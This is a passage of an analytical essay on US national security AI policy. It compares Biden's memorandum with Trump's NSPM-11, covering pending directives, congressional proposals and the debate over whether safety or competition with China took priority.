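In section 3(f), Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance". He did not define the phrase, but it almost certainly includes the framework, which the memorandum had called for and the White House had published alongside it.

EPIC, the privacy group, objected that Trump had removed the framework's detailed steps for protecting rights and put nothing comparable in their place. That was true on 5 June, but in section 3(c) he gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems, as consistent as appropriate with OMB's current civilian rules. Those rules still require safeguards for high-impact uses. Whether EPIC's objection holds in the long run depends on the new policy.

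The choice of who writes the framework may affect its content. Senior officials from across the national security agencies had approved Biden's framework. The committee that Trump chose has a narrower job, which the White House set out in NSPM-12: setting basic cybersecurity requirements and holding the owners of national security systems to them. It may have more expertise in cybersecurity than in preventing the harm these systems can do to people, though OMB has experience with civil rights rules.

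In the meantime, some of the framework's limits survived elsewhere. Congress had enacted a policy on human control over the execution of nuclear decisions. The intelligence agencies' AI directive also remained, because Trump told agencies to update their own rules only after the new guidance appeared. But that directive takes its minimum safeguards from the framework, and it is unclear whether they still applied once the framework was rescinded. The limits most exposed to repeal were those that had gone beyond existing law and Pentagon policy, such as the ban on detecting emotions.

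EPIC also objected to the phrase "American citizens" in NSPM-11's passages on privacy, because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. A president cannot take those protections away by memorandum, and the same paragraph requires agencies to follow the Constitution without limiting that requirement to citizens. But an official deciding whose data needs extra care might still read the phrase as leaving out permanent residents, whom Biden's rules had explicitly protected as US persons.

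### Whether the change was large

Commentators disagreed about how much Trump had changed policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz found more continuity than change, apart from the White House's rhetoric. He wrote that experts from both parties had long argued that human commanders must remain responsible for military AI, and that both presidents' directives reflect this. The Pentagon had already been expected to revise its directive on autonomous weapons.

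He was much less confident that officials would follow the text. A system based on human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect the courts and Congress, and he doubted that this White House did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that had campaigned for a law to establish the AI Safety Institute, responded more warmly. In Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the group welcomed the plans to update military policies and recruit technical staff.

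Horowitz is largely right about adoption. Both presidents wanted faster purchasing, more specialists, shared computing, and common ways of testing systems. His argument is weaker on the framework and diplomacy. Biden had told agencies which uses to avoid, which records to keep, and who could grant an exception. Trump replaced these instructions with general principles and a promise of further rules, and dropped the effort to spread norms abroad. Commanders may be accountable under both systems, but it is easier to hold them to account for breaking a specific rule than for failing to respect civil liberties in general.

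### The documents due in September and October

Much of NSPM-11's effect depended on documents that officials had yet to write. The most important were due 90 or 120 days after Trump signed it.

| Due date | Document | Who was to produce it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Pentagon | Not specified, though the 2023 version is public |
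| 3 September 2026 | Policy on AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | Not specified |
| 3 September 2026 | Classified annex | Not specified | None |
| 3 September 2026 | Plan for computing power | President's science adviser and OMB | Not specified |
| 3 October 2026 | Joint strategy on AI risks and basic security practices | Intelligence director, Pentagon and NSA | After White House review |
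| 3 October 2026 | Standard testing methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and intelligence director | After review, where appropriate |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring had warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the revision might radically change the American approach to AI in war. One difficulty was agreeing on what to regulate. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on the meaning of "autonomous weapons", and argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of rewriting them.

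Meanwhile, the Pentagon was reorganising around such weapons. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unless the Pentagon has revised the directive privately, it is planning the command under the 2023 rules.

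It is unclear whether officials finished the other documents. The Intelligence Community's web page still listed Biden's framework in November, which suggests that no new policy had replaced it, but the page may be out of date. Outsiders may never be able to confirm that the annex exists. The October deadlines for the joint strategy and the testing methods could also pass without public sign, because officials only had to send them to the White House for review.

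### Congress

Nguyen and Horowitz both wanted Congress to play a larger role. Nguyen proposed that the coming defence and intelligence bills incorporate the main elements of NSPM-11, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent testing. A statute would let legislators define unlawful surveillance instead of leaving the definition to the executive branch or a company's contract.

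At least one proposal responded directly to the Anthropic case. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in California posted on the forum LessWrong, reported that the next year's defence bill would amend the law on supply-chain risk designations to stop the government from applying them to an American company for declining contract terms. Since the Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, changing only one might leave it free to use the other. The Pentagon could also still buy from a company that accepts all lawful uses, so the provision would protect a developer from blacklisting without giving it any say over how the armed forces use AI.

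## Whether the memorandum put winning the race ahead of safety

In section 1 of the memorandum, Biden warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government used AI for national security with "responsible speed" and made sure American AI was safe. Readers have disagreed about which aim mattered more. Jake Sullivan and the other drafters said there was no need to choose. Some critics thought safety was included to help the United States compete with China, while others thought the aims were right but the orders were too weak. Trump's officials complained that the safeguards had held agencies back.

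### Safeguards as a way to go faster

In his speech on the day of the signing, Sullivan's main argument was that settling doubts about whether a system is safe or reliable "will actually enable us to move faster", a claim he called "a little bit counterintuitive". People with such doubts, he said, are slower to experiment with the system. He cited the safety standards that had let early trains run faster, an example Ben Buchanan also used later.

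Suppose an air force unit suspects that an AI model misses cracks in aircraft parts. If nobody has agreed how to test the model, the officer in charge will probably keep having people inspect the parts by hand. A month of trials could show whether the suspicion is right.

Sullivan also argued that the United States could not lead the world in AI "if people do not trust our systems", no matter how many researchers and data centres it had. He said it therefore had to test advanced models before release and work out how they might fail.

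A year later, two former White House officials applied the argument to companies. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) called the memorandum's guardrails "essential to earning the trust" of AI developers and the public. Tantum Collins had worked on technology for the National Security Council, and Buchanan by then advised AI companies, including Anthropic. But they also wrote that if a single user could one day cause a catastrophe with AI, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation "even if that slows innovation".

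### Safety in the service of competition

Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, wrote in the Just Security collection that the memorandum was more a call to action than a call for restraint. She found Sullivan's speech just as revealing, and objected to his promise that Americans would "win the competition for the 21st century". Such language "will not help build bridges to China", she wrote, or to the other countries that would have to agree to any global rules.

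In the same collection, Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted 45 uses of "safety", 22 of "human rights" and 16 of "democratic values" in the memorandum. He summed up its tone as "we're the good guys!" and thought so many appeals to principle might make a reader forget that the underlying purpose was to prepare agencies to build AI into all their military, intelligence and police work.

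In *AI #88*, published within days of the signing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the plan "an AI race and cold war against China". He noted that section 5 treats "allies and partners" separately from "competitors", and he would have liked explicit language about bringing China "inside the tent". He also complained that the section on diplomacy mentions none of the catastrophic dangers, on which he thought countries most needed to cooperate. He did not oppose competition as such, and was enthusiastic about recruiting the world's best researchers, especially from China.

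Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned against "a purely competitive approach". He argued that unless the United States actively worked with rivals, it would find it harder to build a stable international system, which was one of the memorandum's own objectives.

Together these criticisms make a serious case. If officials value safety because it helps the country compete, they have less reason to defend it when it slows development. If China's leaders conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, they have a reason to speed up, which gives Americans a reason to do the same. Rosen predicted a failure to cooperate but did not mention such an arms race.

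Readers who welcomed competition noticed the same emphasis. Castro (2024) wrote in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* that the memorandum showed the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. Sullivan's later summary also supports the critics. In the summer of 2025, he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the memorandum's message was that agencies were behind in using AI and had to move faster. His answer did not mention safeguards, but he had been asked how well Washington understood the technology.

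### Right aims, weak orders

Chaudhry, who wanted compulsory requirements for developers, still praised many of the memorandum's provisions. Mowshowitz objected that testing was voluntary, asking, "What do they plan to do when Meta says no?" The memorandum does not specify what the government would do if a developer refused. He also thought the government should test whichever models were dangerous enough to need it, rather than set a target of two. He was glad that the list of dangers included models that could build other dangerous models, but wanted the guidance for developers to cover more of the catastrophic risks.

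The international lawyer Thompson Chengeta made a similar complaint about diplomacy. In the Just Security collection, he wrote that voluntary texts such as the Political Declaration on military AI were a useful start, but that only binding treaties could fill the gap in international law. He proposed a general convention on military AI, with separate protocols for particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. Civil-liberties groups raised a similar objection to the government's own use of AI, because agencies would judge their own compliance.

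For these critics it hardly mattered whether Biden's officials sincerely cared about safety. A reckless developer could ignore them, and so could another government.

### Safeguards as a burden

Trump's officials based their argument on the chain of command. In the text of NSPM-11 published by the White House, Trump traced accountability from voters through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A commander answers for a bad decision whether or not AI contributed to it. On this view, Biden's extra boards, inventories and written assessments took time without making anyone more responsible, while rivals, whom Trump accused of neglecting human oversight, faced no such delay.

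Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute had made a milder version of this case in October 2024. He wrote in the Just Security collection that China "will not respect U.S. limitations or guardrails", so the United States should be careful not to restrict its own agencies and companies too much. He also pointed out that an office in the Commerce Department, outside the national security agencies, would coordinate many of the requirements. R Street's *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* argued that rivals' efforts to overtake the United States should be "our guiding light" in both civilian and military AI policy. Pugh and his institute still wanted agencies to use AI responsibly.

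Trump also kept some safeguards, such as testing, that protect the soldiers and analysts who rely on AI systems. He dropped the detailed rules that protected the people on whom agencies used AI, such as travellers and asylum seekers. He and Biden therefore disagreed mostly about which safeguards were worth the time they took.

### Whether safeguards slow anyone down

Sullivan's 2025 interview weakens both his own argument and Trump's. The host, Nathan Labenz, said he had heard that White House staff still had nothing like ChatGPT at work. Sullivan acknowledged the problem and blamed a government culture slow to adopt new technology, along with legal issues, especially on classified systems. He said the obstacles at the Pentagon were the bureaucracy, Congress and the large defence contractors.

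Clear rules on risk might have resolved some of the legal issues, but they would not have changed the culture or the contractors. Most of these obstacles existed long before Biden's safeguards, so removing the safeguards would not have eliminated them.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was a hard test of the claim about companies' trust. The framework banned neither of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow, so it could not give the company the assurance it wanted. Stricter rules might have done so, but the Pentagon might have refused to accept them, since it rejected the same limits in a contract.

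Safety and speed conflict more plainly for developers, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Sullivan's railway comparison is weaker here. A railway that runs unsafe trains wrecks its own property and frightens away passengers, but if a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer. The developer therefore has less reason of its own to accept a delay.

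### Whether a lead buys time for caution

Many who want the United States to stay ahead in AI argue that a lead gives it time to be careful. A country that is a year ahead can spend three months on testing and still be nine months ahead, whereas a country level with its rival would fall behind by doing the same. Section 3 of the text published by the White House hints at this argument when it says that American leadership helps "like-minded entities" to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents together.

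Buchanan and Collins thought a lead would help with some dangers more than others. Staying ahead could stop authoritarian states from using AI to reshape the world order. They called other dangers "trickier to mitigate", such as a lone user who designs a deadly pathogen, or a powerful system that causes an accident by acting in ways its makers did not intend. A lead helps with these only if someone uses the extra time to make models safer.

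It is not obvious who would use the country's lead over China to allow more time for testing. Companies decide when to release their models, and they compete with one another as well as with China. If Anthropic is only a month behind OpenAI, OpenAI cannot spend three months on testing without risking being overtaken, even if the best Chinese laboratory is a year behind. The memorandum offered no way around this, since it promoted competition among American developers and gave no agency the power to make them all wait.

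The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a disagreement between people who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and people who expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. If imitation is quick, rivals will soon catch up with a leader that pauses. Theft speeds up imitation, so the memorandum's measures against spies made it easier for the United States to be cautious as well as to compete.

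Labenz also said that supporters of export controls on chips had first hoped to deny China advanced military applications, and then to stop it building frontier models at all. By his account, some had since settled for the hope that the United States could run ten times as many AI agents as China. That advantage may be valuable, but it gives no extra time for testing if both countries have equally dangerous models. Sullivan had not seen the tenfold estimate in context and did not accept that the aim had shrunk. He wanted the United States to be first to reach very powerful AI, and thought that denying China the best chips would help.

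By 2026 Sullivan had stopped describing the contest as a race to a finish line. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) calls that picture "misleading and counterproductive" because the competition has no end date and takes place in many industries at once. If he is right, governments could not leave safety until after they had won, and would have to test models while they compete. The memorandum fits this view better than his speech did, because it directed the Commerce Department to set up permanent testing straight away.

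Countries could also gain time by slowing down together. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls but said the situation needed practical solutions. A joint slowdown would make a national lead less important, but it would work only if rivals took part.

### Whether rivals respond to American declarations

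Rosen's criticism assumes that China listens to how American officials describe the competition. The record does not show that such language ended cooperation. Sullivan noted in his speech that China had co-sponsored the American UN resolution on AI. The Geneva talks also went ahead, and Xi agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons three weeks after Sullivan promised to win the competition. Gentler language might have achieved more, but there is no way to check.

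On the podcast, Labenz made a more alarming version of the argument. He said the United States had cut off Japan's oil before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Japan's leaders decided they had to fight while they still could. China's leaders might see the chip controls the same way, he suggested, especially when Americans call chips the new oil.

Sullivan replied that he had seen no sign China had decided to go to war over the controls. Unlike a full oil embargo, they covered only the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and China had export controls of its own. He also said that people who make this argument tend to claim the controls don't work, in which case China would have little reason to retaliate. That last point was a weak answer to Labenz, who thought the controls would work for at least a few years.

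In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan adds that China's leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before the United States considered the controls. He also thinks China is running a different race, aiming more to control production and essential materials than to make each breakthrough first. This is decent evidence that American policy did not start China's drive to make its own chips, but it does not rule out that the controls changed its pace.

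If China mostly follows its own plans, American talk of winning is less to blame for the race, but American safeguards are also less likely to inspire Chinese ones. In CSET's collection of expert comments, Owen Daniels thought the memorandum reinforced earlier "costly signals" that the United States would develop military AI responsibly. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether competitors would believe those signals or make similar commitments. Competitors had less reason to believe the signals after Trump rescinded the memorandum.

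In the Just Security collection, Bill Drexel of CNAS doubted that declarations were the best way to gain influence. He criticised the United States for talking at length about norms and risks while China offered developing countries practical help with skills and infrastructure, which he thought could eventually give China more say over global standards. On his account, the memorandum did too little to compete abroad, which is almost the opposite of Rosen's complaint.

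Sullivan did think declarations could do harm. When Labenz asked whether both countries should renounce the pursuit of strategic dominance, Sullivan preferred some uncertainty to "explicit declarations one way or the other", a more careful position than the ending of his 2024 speech. But he and Rosen disliked the language of a race for different reasons. She feared it would drive other countries away, while he thought it led Americans to neglect manufacturing and the everyday use of new technology.

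### Counting the orders

The 30 tasks with deadlines in the memorandum's public text offer a check on these readings.

| Subject | Tasks with a deadline | Whether companies had to consent |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting the AI industry (3.1) | 4 | No |
| Protecting it from foreign spies (3.2) | 2 | No |
| Testing models and reducing risks (3.3) | 13 | Yes for one; usually for another |
| Adopting AI in government (4.1) | 4 | No |
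| Governing the government's use (4.2) | 2 | No |
| Diplomacy (5) | 1 | No |
| Coordination and reporting (6) | 4 | No |

Testing and risk reduction account for 13 of the 30, more than promotion, protection and adoption combined. The count is strong evidence against the charge that Biden neglected safety.

Those 13 tasks are less impressive when examined individually. Three concern biological and chemical research more than the testing of companies' models. Most of the others call for plans, guidance, testing methods or reports, and only two require an agency to test a model.

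Those two tasks also depended most on companies' help. The AI Safety Institute could not test unreleased models without their developers' consent, and the Energy Department also needed consent for its first nuclear evaluation unless it used an open-weight or government model. All 30 tasks were binding only on agencies, not on companies.

Counting deadlines also understates how much Biden did to speed up AI. Most of his orders on promoting the industry and adopting AI had no deadline, including those to coordinate faster permits for data centres, bring in foreign experts and approve AI systems more quickly. Officials may set a deadline because a task is new or has a clear end, regardless of how important it is. The count also gives a single report the same weight as a permanent testing programme, and it leaves out the classified annex, which may have contained many more orders about competing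 with adversaries.

A count also can't reveal motives. A test of whether a model can help hackers protects the public, but the NSA may also learn from it which model would be most useful for its own operations. Hendrix's tally of words has the same limit, because a document could use "safety" 45 times with deep concern for it or with none.

### What was to happen when safety and speed conflicted

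When speed and safety conflicted, the memorandum made caution the default within the government by requiring agencies to justify high-impact uses of AI. But it also directed agencies to create waivers that balanced the safeguards against the need to "preserve and advance critical agency missions", so agencies could still put speed ahead of caution.

Companies faced no such default, since a developer could release a model whatever the institute found. Biden left the choice between winning and safety to companies with strong commercial reasons to hurry, though he did not rank winning first himself. The charge is hard to sustain against his orders to agencies, but it describes his policy towards developers more fairly. He offered them faster permits, skilled immigrants and help against spies without requiring any of them to pass a safety test in return.
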